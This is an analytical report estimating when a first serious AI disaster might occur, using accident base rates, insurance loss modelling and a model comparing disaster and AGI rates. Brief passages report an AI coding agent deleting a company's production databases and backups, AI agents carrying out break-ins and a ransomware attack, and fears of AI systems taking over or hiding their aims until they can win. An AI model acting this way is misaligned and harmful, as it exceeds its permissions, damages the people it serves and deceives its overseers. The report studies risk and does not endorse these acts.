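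By contrast, Rose and Sweeting (2016) looked only at accidents in which a reactor core melted, and found little or no learning effect. They estimated one such accident for every 3,704 years of reactor operation, or about one a decade with 388 reactors running. Both studies could be right if the industry learned to prevent ordinary accidents but not the worst ones. There have been too few meltdowns to be sure, and the two studies are not fully independent, because Rose and Sweeting relied partly on data that Sovacool had compiled.

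Both studies imply higher risks than the industry's own estimates, for which engineers list the ways a plant could fail and assign each a probability. Those estimates leave out failures the engineers didn't think of, especially chains of failures. AI developers who estimate risk from a list of threat scenarios can make the same mistake.

### The Hindenburg and Chernobyl as analogies

Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, expects a serious AI failure and compares it to the loss of the airship *Hindenburg* in 1937. Futurism's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* quotes him as telling *The Guardian* that the disaster left airships "a dead technology" and that "a similar moment is a real risk for AI". According to RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026), he thinks commercial pressure is pushing companies to release AI products too early. His examples of what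 might go wrong are a lethal software update for self-driving vehicles and an AI-driven breach of airline systems. The Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026) summarises his technical argument that current systems can't tell what is true and have no sense of the limits of their knowledge.

The *Hindenburg* killed 36 people, so it would not have counted as a serious disaster under a 50-death threshold. The earlier losses of the *Dixmude* and the American navy's *Akron*, which killed 73 in 1933, would have. The *Hindenburg* is famous because cameras filmed it burning, and aeroplanes were already replacing airships by then. Wooldridge's prediction is mainly about an event that destroys public trust. A crash that killed a few people could do that without resolving any forecasting question in this field.

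Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is often linked with the Chernobyl comparison, but he attributes it to the chief executive of an AI company. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports his account of a private conversation in which the executive, whom he doesn't name, described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case because it would make governments regulate. In this account, the executive ranked possible outcomes but didn't give a probability for such a disaster.

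In November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton forecast that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl", according to NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon*. He meant an attack that uses AI to cut off electricity or halt the financial system, perhaps for a week. Mediafax's *Un laureat Nobel avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea provoca un „Cernobîl digital”* reports that he compared recent break-ins by AI agents to Three Mile Island. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reports in *На нас чекає свій Чорнобиль* that experts interviewed by Axios in October expected a large AI cyberattack within six to twelve months.

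These forecasts go far beyond what the accident records support. A 67% chance over 20 years, spread evenly, is about 5% a year, or 6% from Hinton's interview to the end of 2027. He sounded as though he meant well over 50% for that period. Chernobyl also came seven years after Three Mile Island, which had cost nearly $3 billion, and nothing suggests that the break-ins of 2026 did comparable damage. Hinton could still be right, but the argument for his forecast has to come from what AI agents can now do and who might use them, because the analogy only describes the kind of event he expects.

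### Famous accidents and forgotten technologies

Technologies get onto a list like the one above partly because they had famous accidents. Such lists tend to leave out telephones, typewriters, sewing machines, bicycles, radio, television and microwave ovens, none of which had a disaster with 50 deaths in its early years. Adding these seven would cut the 20-year figure from 67% to 38% (6 of 16), and adding 20 such technologies would cut it to 21%.

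But adding them only makes sense if AI resembles them. A typewriter can't kill 50 people, while a boiler, a train and a fertiliser silo each hold a lot of energy close to a lot of people. AI has no such energy of its own, but companies are using it to control machines that do. The fairest comparison class would probably be technologies that carry, power or connect many people at once, chosen before anyone looks up their accidents. It would include most of the original seven, along with some that have had fewer serious accidents, such as lifts and the telegraph.

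The list may also err in the other direction. Records from the 1830s and from the Soviet Union are patchy, so the first disaster for some of these technologies may have come earlier than the table shows, which would shorten the interval.

### Software and physical harm

Software rarely kills many people at once. NotPetya shut down container ports and disrupted a drug company's production, but nobody has tied mass deaths to it. If only deaths count, none of the five kinds of software had a disaster within 20 years, and Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/7, or 14%. That figure mostly reflects the rule's starting assumption, which keeps the estimate above zero even when no disasters have occurred.

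The 737 MAX crashes are the best-known exception, and in those the software was controlling an aircraft. Whether AI belongs with software or with the older machines therefore depends on how people use it. A chatbot that writes emails belongs with software, but forecasts for a system that drives lorries, balances a power grid or recommends targets should start from the accident record of lorries, grids or artillery and consider whether the system makes that record better or worse. The distinction matters less for forecasting questions about $1 billion of damage, because software has already caused that much damage several times.

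### Speed and scale

AI is spreading faster than any technology in the table. Railways had been running for 17 years at the time of the Versailles fire and still covered only a small part of Europe, while generative AI reached about half the population within three years. Calendar years may therefore be the wrong unit for comparing them. In the nuclear data, accidents rise with the number of reactors. At 0.003 accidents per reactor per year, 388 reactors would have just over one accident a year, while 40 would have one every eight years. Other things being equal, a technology that grows ten times faster should have its first disaster sooner.

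*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, an econometric study of steamboat explosions on America's western rivers, found that boilers became steadily safer per passenger-mile from the beginning. But traffic also grew, and an explosion on a boat as crowded as the *Moselle* had far more victims. AI could likewise make fewer errors per task while its worst accidents become larger.

Measuring by use instead of years also makes AI look safer than early networked software. AI already has more users than the internet had when ILOVEYOU spread, and no single AI event has clearly cost $1 billion. On that measure, a forecaster should lower the 67%. But most AI use is conversation, which can do only limited harm at once. AI acting without supervision on networks and machines is more like the older technologies, and there has been little of it so far. That much shorter record includes the attack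 on Hugging Face by hundreds of agents within a few days in July 2026.

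## What insurers expect from large AI losses

Forecasters can use past accident records to estimate how long a new technology will run before a serious disaster. Insurers use such records to set next year's premiums, and they have good reason to be careful because they lose money when they guess wrong. But they estimate only the claims they expect to pay, which leaves out uninsured deaths and damage.

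### How insurers estimate rare losses

An insurer prices common losses using their frequency and severity, which Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) defines as the number of claims per policy and the average cost of a claim. If one policy in 100 leads to a claim each year and the average claim costs $1 million, the insurer expects to pay $10,000 per policy a year and adds its expenses and profit to set the premium.

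Modelling firms estimate disaster losses by simulating thousands of possible years, each with its own storms or cyberattacks, and adding up what the insurer would pay in each. Averages are little help because most years have no disasters. Sorting the simulated years by total loss gives an exceedance curve, which shows the yearly chance that losses exceed any given amount. In 10,000 simulated years, the 200th-largest loss is the 1-in-50-year loss and the 50th-largest is the 1-in-200-year loss. European and British regulators require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a 1-in-200-year loss. Losses that large have a 0.5% chance of occurring next year and about a 5% chance of occurring within ten years.

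Modellers can compare their loss estimates for natural disasters with decades of claims, but AI has no comparable history. Verisk's *2025 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses* (2025) puts the average insured loss from natural disasters at $152 billion a year, while actual losses over the previous five years averaged $132 billion.

### One model behind thousands of policies

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms that use AI, and each firm has a 1% chance a year of a failure that costs the insurer $1 million. The insurer pays an average of $100 million a year, whether or not the failures are connected.

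If each firm uses a different system and the failures are independent, the number of claims will rarely be far from 100. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so even a 1-in-200 year has about 127 claims. If all the firms depend on one model that fails everywhere at once, there is a 1% chance each year of 10,000 claims and otherwise there are none. The table's third row combines these cases. Each firm has a 0.9% chance of a failure of its own, and there is a 0.1% chance that a shared fault hits every firm.

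| Policies | Average year | 1-in-50 loss | 1-in-200 loss | 1-in-2,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent systems | $100 million | $121 million | $127 million | $134 million |
| One model for every firm | $100 million | Nothing | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Mostly independent, rare shared fault | $100 million | $110 million | $116 million | $10 billion |

An insurer in the third row has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a loss that could bankrupt it. If it checked only its 1-in-200 loss, it would conclude that it was safer than an insurer with fully independent policies.

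Real insurers worry about this kind of accumulation. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not thousands of claims that all stem from the same AI provider's mistake, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. An insurer can limit its hurricane losses by selling policies in several regions, but the same few AI models serve firms everywhere. One fault could also trigger claims under cyber, liability and business interruption policies at once, as Global Reinsurance notes in its account of a study by the Swiss Re Institute, the reinsurer Swiss Re's research arm. (Reinsurers sell insurance to insurers.)

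### Estimates for cyber disasters of any cause

Most published estimates of large losses cover cyber events in general. Advisen's *Cyber Models Put 1:200-Year Loss Event at Up to $33.4B* (2023) reports that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter ran data from 1.8 million policies through three leading cyber models. The models estimated the industry's 1-in-200-year loss at $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion, and the costliest scenario was an outbreak of ransomware or other malicious software. The estimates varied more for the 1-in-50-year loss, from $5.5 billion to about $24 billion. Guy Carpenter warned insurers not to take the models at face value, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber loss models still render a scatterplot, variance runs high*.

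If the 1-in-50 loss is at least $5.5 billion, the lowest of these estimates, then the yearly chance of a cyber event that costs insurers over $1 billion is above 2%, which is at least 18% over a decade. Many firms have no cyber insurance, so the chance of $1 billion in total damage is higher. But these figures include outages and attacks in which AI plays no part, and the models predate the AI agents of 2025 and 2026.

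The three models may also share assumptions, because few people do this work. The Geneva Association (2023), an insurance industry research body, thanked staff from CyberCube, Guidewire Cyence and Guy Carpenter for help with its report on cyber accumulation. CyberCube and Guidewire Cyence built two of the three models that Guy Carpenter compared.

The largest published figure comes from a scenario that doesn't involve AI. The London insurance market Lloyd's (2023) worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies on a scenario in which hackers attack a major payments system. Global output falls by $2.2 trillion over five years in the mildest of three versions and $16 trillion in the worst. Lloyd's gives the three versions a combined probability of 3.94% within five years. But it also labels them 1-in-30, 1-in-200 and 1-in-1,000-year events, which would make 3.94% roughly the chance for a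 single year and put the chance over five years at about 18%.

### Estimates that are about AI

Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, expects AI agents to affect the frequency of cyberattacks more than their severity in the near term (*Cyber insurance*, 2026). More attacks would still mean more chances of a very large one. If the number of attacks doubles and the mix of sizes stays the same, the expected number of billion-dollar attacks doubles too.

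Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* similarly concludes that AI is mainly amplifying existing cyber risks, and says claims related to AI "remain limited". Neither reinsurer gives a probability for a large loss caused by AI.

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, the modelling firm CyberCube published its existing estimates of the chances of a bad year for cyber insurers. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* gives a 25% chance that the loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, will end up 10 points above plan, and a 10% chance that it will end up 20 points above plan. Swiss Re expects cyber premiums of $16.4 billion worldwide in 2026, so if CyberCube's figures apply to the whole market, a 20-point overshoot would mean about $3.3 billion in extra claims. The extra claims could come from many small attacks or one large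 one, and from any cause.

| Estimate | Size of loss | Probability | Specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guy Carpenter, one cyber event | $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion, insured | 0.5% a year | No |
| Lloyd's, payments attack | $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion of global output | About 4% in five years, or about 18% | No |
| CyberCube, bad year for cyber insurers | Loss ratio 20 points above plan | 10% a year | No, though AI prompted its publication |
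| Munich Re, attacks by AI agents | Little change in severity | None given | Yes |
| Specialist AI insurers, legal claims against the largest AI companies | Tens or hundreds of billions of dollars | None given | Yes |

Every probability in the table is for cyber risk in general, so anyone who wants insurers' odds of an AI disaster has to guess what share of that risk AI will cause. Aon has forecast that nearly 20% of cyberattacks will involve generative AI by 2027, but most attacks are small, so this is a poor guide to AI's share of the largest ones. Past losses don't help much either. Americans reported $893 million in losses from AI-enabled fraud to the FBI in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). That is about 4% of all losses from cyber-enabled crime reported that year, and it came from many separate frauds.

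### What underwriters think of AI scenarios

The Lloyd's Market Association (2026), which represents firms that insure through Lloyd's, listed 65 ways in which AI could cause an insured loss. Several could kill 50 people. In one, an AI system contaminates drinking water, and in another, a faulty face recognition system leads to an airport bombing. The list also includes a systemic failure of automated vehicles.

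In mid-2025, the Lloyd's Market Association asked its members, nearly all of them underwriters, how widely firms were using AI in various scenarios and how large the losses might be. It converted the answers into scores from 1 to 5 for viability and magnitude. It received 144 responses, and only four scenarios had enough answers to report.

| Scenario | Viability | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| AI malfunction takes a firm's systems offline | 3.42 | 2.87 |
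| Professional gives a client wrong advice from AI | 2.82 | 3.80 |
| Self-driving car injures a passenger | 2.60 | 3.15 |
| Defective product designed or made by AI | 1.45 | 3.15 |

The association concluded that underwriters were only modestly concerned about these scenarios. However, the ratings are weak evidence about disasters. Viability rates how plausible a loss is but doesn't give a probability, and magnitude measures a loss as a share of the policy's limit, so a small policy that pays out in full scores 5. The percentages in the results suggest that only about eight people answered the question about AI taking systems offline.

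The association also removed the cases that matter most here from its survey list: a power cut caused by an AI malfunction, the use of AI to plan terrorism, and scenarios in which many property or liability claims arrive at once. The remaining cases are mostly single claims against single firms.

### Exclusions and new policies

In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Berkley's wording would bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even in products that merely contain it. AIG told regulators it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately but wanted the option to do so later.

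Verisk, which writes the standard policy wording most American insurers use, published three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains that the broadest, CG 40 47, removes injury, property damage and advertising claims from a firm's general liability cover. CG 40 48 removes only advertising and similar personal claims, such as defamation, and keeps cover for physical harm. CG 35 08 applies to liability for products and completed work.

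State insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of such requests by April 2026, according to a report in The Information cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

Infosecurity Magazine reports that leading cyber insurers, by contrast, now state explicitly that they cover security failures caused by AI. But a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim, and some insurers exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers. For an insurer, that exclusion makes the third row of the worked example resemble the first again.

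A few firms sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re's policy against model errors pays up to $50 million, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

### After the break-ins of 2026

Insurers responded to the break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026 more by reviewing their policy wording than by withdrawing cover. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among those adapting their cyber policies, and that most are clarifying how the existing language applies. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) says that, as of December, few insurers had adopted exclusions that would have denied cover to a victim like Hugging Face.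 The law firm thinks policyholders would strongly resist such exclusions, because a cyber policy without this cover would be worth much less.

Insurance coverage is less clear when no outsider breaks in, because many cyber policies pay only after unauthorised access. In April 2026, a coding agent with valid credentials deleted the production databases and backups of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. If an agent with valid credentials shut down a power network, the operator could face the same uncertainty over coverage.

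A ransomware attack that summer worried underwriters for a different reason. The security firm Sysdig believes that an AI agent carried out the whole attack, in more than 600 steps. The agent got in through a known software flaw and credentials that nobody had changed, weaknesses that many systems share. Artzt and deVadoss point out in *Agentic AI and the law* that a machine could cheaply repeat such an attack against thousands of targets at once.

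### What an exclusion shows

An insurer might exclude AI losses because it expects large ones, or because it can't price them. The worked example shows how an unlikely loss can still be too expensive to insure.

The insurer with independent policies and the one whose customers share a single model both have expected claims of $100 million a year. Suppose investors want 8% a year on any capital they put at risk. To cover its claims in a 1-in-200 year, the first insurer needs about $27 million beyond its expected claims, which costs it $2 million a year. The second needs $9.9 billion, which costs about $790 million a year. The first can charge a little over $10,000 per policy, while the second has to charge about $89,000. Few firms would pay that, so the second insurer would probably exclude the risk even though it expects a failure only once a century.

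The details of the recent exclusions also suggest that insurers are worried about something other than disasters. The insurers cited lawsuits over false statements and an airline's chatbot that invented a discount, and one of Verisk's three forms still allows cover for physical harm. Insurers also want to remove uncertainty about policies they wrote without AI in mind, as they did with cyberattacks a decade ago. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far. Insurers therefore have a reason to change the wording even if they expect nothing worse.

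Insurers' refusal to cover a risk is weak evidence about when a disaster will happen. In the 1950s, no insurer would provide unlimited cover for a nuclear accident, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The first billion-dollar accident at a commercial nuclear plant came about 20 years later.

Prices might be better evidence than exclusions, and they give little sign that insurers are alarmed. Swiss Re reports that cyber insurance rates fell by about 13% in 2025 and 5% in 2026, the fourth year of decline in a row. It attributes the fall to competition among insurers, who want to sell more cover than customers want to buy. Prices also tend to follow losses. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?* reports that ransomware claims cost insurers about $500 million in 2019, and that prices rose sharply only after losses had started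 to climb. Falling cyber rates are therefore only weak evidence that a large AI-driven attack is unlikely.

### Who gains from the warnings

Many of the people who warn about AI losses sell protection against them. A founder of the AI insurer Armilla says in Global Reinsurance that the question is not whether AI will create systemic events "but when". The estimate that claims against the largest AI companies could reach tens or hundreds of billions of dollars comes from Testudo and other specialist insurers. CyberCube sells the models that it urges insurers to extend to AI, and brokers such as Aon earn commission on new cover. Swiss Re suggests that some large companies may need to double their cyber insurance limits, which would bring in more premium.

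An insurer that wants to keep selling cyber policies, by contrast, has reason to describe AI as a familiar risk, and Munich Re has called some of the discussion about AI agents "more like hype". The underwriters in the Lloyd's Market Association survey were judging risks in the kinds of insurance they sell.

Insurers and disaster forecasters also mean different things by "large" losses. S&P Global reports that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had pirated. The settlement exceeds the $1 billion threshold in several forecasting questions, but it would not qualify as a disaster under any of them. Some of the hundreds of billions of dollars in predicted losses would come from cases like this.

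### Losses too large for private insurers

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI, estimates that private insurers could cover catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though these would strain the market. It describes larger "societal-scale risks", such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or attacks with biological weapons, as almost uninsurable. On this estimate, private insurers could cover a disaster at the $1 billion threshold of the Metaculus and Manifold questions but probably not one at the $100 billion threshold of the LEAP survey. According to the proposal, insurers will also always struggle to price criminal misuse, which includes many of the cyberattacks that LEAP's forecasters expect.

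It calls for new institutions and new sources of capital to cover catastrophes from the most advanced AI. Catastrophe bonds already provide capital for hurricane losses. Investors receive extra interest but lose their money if losses pass a set amount. Similar bonds for AI would give forecasters a price set by investors with large sums at stake, which they now lack. Investors usually want more extra interest than they expect to lose, so a bond that paid 5 percentage points of extra interest a year would imply that they thought the chance of losing everything was below about 5% a year.

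## The chance that a disaster comes before transformative AI

The chance that a disaster comes before transformative AI depends on both how likely a disaster is each year and how soon transformative AI arrives. Few forecasts cover both events, so the simplest way to estimate which will come first is to give each one a yearly rate and compare the rates.

### A race between two rates

Suppose that a serious disaster has a fixed chance *d* of happening on any given day, that transformative AI has a fixed chance *t* of arriving on any given day, and that neither affects the other. Both chances are so small that the two events will almost never fall on the same day, so the chance that one of them happens on a given day is *d* + *t*. A day on which nothing happens leaves the odds for the next day unchanged. The order therefore depends only on the first day when something happens, and the chance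 that it is the disaster is

*d*/(*d* + *t*)

Adding up the probabilities for each day gives the same answer. The disaster comes first on day one with probability *d*. It comes first on day two with probability (1 − *d* − *t*) × *d*, because day one has to pass without either event. Each later day adds another factor of (1 − *d* − *t*), and the series sums to *d*/(*d* + *t*).

Only the ratio between the two rates matters, so yearly rates work as well as daily ones. A probability *p* over *n* years equals a steady rate of −ln(1 − *p*)/*n* a year. The LEAP experts' 62% chance of a disaster by 2050 gives a rate of about 4% a year. For an event with a median date *n* years away, the rate is 0.69/*n* a year.

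### How soon forecasters expect AGI

Most forecasters give dates for AGI or something like it, so this section uses AGI in place of transformative AI. The LEAP experts' median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they consider 80% likely. Without that assumption, their chance of AGI reaches 50% around 2057. This is about halfway between their median and their 75% date of 2065, which puts the chance under the assumption at roughly 62.5%, and 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%.

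Metaculus forecasters expect AGI much sooner. The median forecast on the site's main question on the subject, Anthony's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), was June 2033 in October 2025 and October 2032 in July 2026. At another point in 2026 the median was 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the forecast running from March 2028 to October 2036.

The shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Inc. Russia reports that later that month Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%.

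The table uses a disaster rate of 4% a year throughout. It counts years from the end of 2026, except for the AI Futures Project's forecast, where it counts from the day of publication.

| AGI forecast | AGI rate per year | Chance that the disaster comes first |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, allowing for no AGI before 2100: median about 2057 | 2.2% | 64% |
| LEAP experts, if AGI arrives before 2100: median 2050 | 2.9% | 58% |
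| Metaculus, July 2026: median October 2032 | 12% | 25% |
| Metaculus, also 2026: median November 2030 | 18% | 18% |
| AI Futures Project: 35% to 65% before 2028 | 38% to 92% | 4% to 10% |

Forecasts from LEAP's superforecasters imply a 60% chance that the disaster comes first, close to the figure for its experts. The superforecasters' disaster rate is higher, at 4.9%, but their median year for AGI is earlier, at 2047.

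### How much weight the dates deserve

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have changed a lot. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in early 2024, 2028 in February 2025 and the end of 2029 by August 2025, according to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for an "automated coder" moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Then in November, Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher, defined by the same comparison for human researchers, fell from about 2030 to 2027.

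The main reason for the November change was a METR report on Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and estimated that it was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then extended several trends, including the speed-ups that Anthropic's employees report and the share of research tasks that AI has automated. These simple extrapolations mostly put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

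Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic withheld the report's most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 a little under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Naam raises a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour well-defined tasks that a computer can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work. Between June and October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the fast forecasts predicted. However, Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR's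 claim was about.

Some evidence also counts against the slow forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In spring 2026, LEAP asked its panel for the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, and the median expert answered 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' median of 2050 is therefore probably too late, but an error about the next few months of one benchmark doesn't show by how much.

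### Taking both rates from the same people

The rows for Metaculus and the AI Futures Project combine one group's disaster forecast with another group's AGI forecast. This is a problem because people who expect AGI soon usually also think AI is more dangerous in the meantime.

Metaculus forecasts from October 2025 give an 80% chance of an AI malfunction that causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032, and a median date of June 2033 for AGI. These are equivalent to constant rates of about 26% and 9% a year. At those rates, the malfunction has a 74% chance of coming first. Using the 40% forecast on the stricter malfunction question instead lowers that chance to 47%.

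So the 25% in the table is the view of somebody who trusts Metaculus about AGI and LEAP about disasters. Metaculus forecasters themselves seem to expect a billion-dollar disaster first. Combining the two sources may be reasonable, but it needs a justification, such as evidence that Metaculus forecasters are good at judging AI progress and bad at judging accidents.

### Rates that change over time

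Neither rate is likely to stay constant. If both grow in proportion, both events tend to come sooner, but the chance that the disaster comes first stays the same. That chance changes only when one rate grows faster than the other.

LEAP's answers suggest that the disaster rate changes little over time. Combining the experts' timing with their 62% gives a rate of about 3% a year until the end of 2031, 5% from 2032 to 2035 and 4% after that. Using these rates instead of a constant 4% lowers the 18% in the table to 17%.

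The shape of the AGI forecast doesn't matter much either. The LEAP experts' 25%, 50% and 75% dates for AGI (2039, 2050 and 2065) divide their forecast into four equally likely parts. The table shows the chance of a disaster before the middle of each part.

| AGI arrives | Chance of a disaster by then |
|---|---|
| Mid-2033 | 23% |
| Mid-2045 | 52% |
| Mid-2058 | 72% |
| Mid-2083 | 90% |

The average is 59%, almost the same as the 58% from the simple formula.

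A slowdown in AI development could make a larger difference. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has stated that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so any pause would push its dates back. If a pause halved the AGI rate from the middle of the project's November range, from 61% a year to about 30%, and left the disaster rate unchanged, the chance of a disaster first would double to 12%. AI systems already in hospitals and power networks would keep running during a pause, so the disaster rate would probably fall by less than the AGI rate. A slowdown that followed a serious disaster would not change the order, because the disaster would already have come first.

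### When rapid progress raises both rates

The formula also assumes that the two events are independent, but rapid progress would probably bring both forward. Suppose a fast world and a slow world are equally likely, and AGI arrives at a rate of 20% a year in the fast world and 2% in the slow one. The disaster rate averages 4% across the two worlds, but it may be higher in the fast one.

| Disaster rate in the fast world compared with the slow one | Disaster first, fast world | Disaster first, slow world | Overall |
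|---|---|---|---|
| The same (4% in both) | 17% | 67% | 42% |
| 1.5 times as high (4.8% and 3.2%) | 19% | 62% | 40% |
| 5 times as high (6.7% and 1.3%) | 25% | 40% | 32.5% |
| 10 times as high (7.3% and 0.7%) | 27% | 27% | 27% |

A stronger link between the speed of AI progress and the danger makes a disaster *less* likely to come first. Most disasters that come before AGI happen in the slow world, where there are decades for one to occur. A stronger link shifts some of the danger to the fast world, where AGI usually arrives before a disaster has had time to happen.

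The strength of the link is unclear because LEAP's experts gave a single disaster forecast rather than separate ones for slow and rapid progress. Their other answers suggest a wide range. They expect cybercrime losses in 2031 to be about 1.5 times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and a global catastrophe by 2050 to be five times as likely. Applying those factors in this example gives 40% and 32.5%, respectively.

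The top row also shows that reducing an uncertain AGI date to one rate can give the wrong answer. Averaging the two AGI rates gives 11% a year, and 4/(4 + 11) is 27%, far below the correct 42%. Someone torn between AGI in three years and AGI in thirty should calculate the chance for each and average the results.

### A disaster during the transition

Everything so far treats transformative AI as arriving on one day, but it could take years to change the world, and those years may be the most dangerous. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, said in November 2026 that there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. Mother Jones calls the prediction of an overthrow that soon an outlier even among people who worry about AI. According to Zvi, Christiano also thinks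 that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months, so he probably meant a disaster caused by very advanced AI, possibly one much worse than a serious disaster.

If "a reasonable chance" means 10%, the rate is about 21% a year, five times LEAP's. Combined with the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, that rate would put the disaster first about 26% of the time, compared with 6% at LEAP's rate. Here too, people who expect AGI very soon also forecast a much higher disaster rate.

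Disasters during the transition could add substantially to the overall risk. With the July Metaculus date, the chance of a disaster before the transition begins is 25%. In the other 75% of cases, if the transition lasts three years and has a disaster rate of 20% a year, the chance of a disaster during it is 45%. The overall chance of a disaster before the *end* of the transition is then 25% + (75% × 45%), or 59%. If the transition lasts only six months, the overall chance is 32%.

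The chance of a disaster before transformative AI depends on what "transformative AI" means. Open Philanthropy uses the term for AI that sets off the transition to a transformed world, so a disaster halfway through that transition would not count. It would count under a definition that requires AI to have already transformed the world.

Definitions of AGI make just as much difference. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus criteria, requires one unified system that can reliably pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. LEAP's definition includes no such test. In a large survey of AI researchers covered in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. At a disaster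 rate of 4% a year, the chance that the disaster comes first is 55% with the 2047 date and 84% with the 2116 date. Even with the same definition, the way a question is framed can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, according to the review.

### Serious disasters and global catastrophes

The LEAP experts' forecasts for 2050 are a 62% chance of a serious AI disaster and a 2% chance of a global catastrophe from AI. These correspond to steady rates of about 4% and 0.08% a year, so the formula gives a 98% chance that the first of the two to happen will be the serious disaster.

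The 98% is high mainly because it includes all the futures in which a disaster happens and no catastrophe ever follows. The share of global catastrophes that would come with an earlier disaster as a warning could be much lower. If the two are unconnected and a catastrophe before 2051 is equally likely in any year, the average chance that a disaster would already have happened is only 36%. A catastrophe in 2030 would leave little time for an earlier disaster, while one in 2050 would leave 24 years.

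The 36% estimate depends on when catastrophes are likely to happen. In LEAP's rapid scenario, the risk of a global catastrophe rises from 1% by 2030 to 5% by 2050, so about four-fifths of the risk comes after AI is capable enough to meet most definitions of AGI. If catastrophes happen mainly in the late 2040s, the chance of an earlier disaster rises to nearly 60%.

A connection between the two could move the figure much further in either direction. If accidents grow worse as AI spreads, an earlier disaster would be almost certain. But an AI system that hid its aims until it could win, as Kokotajlo fears, might give no warning. LEAP's medians are consistent with both possibilities because they don't show whether a smaller disaster would come first in the 2% of futures with a catastrophe.
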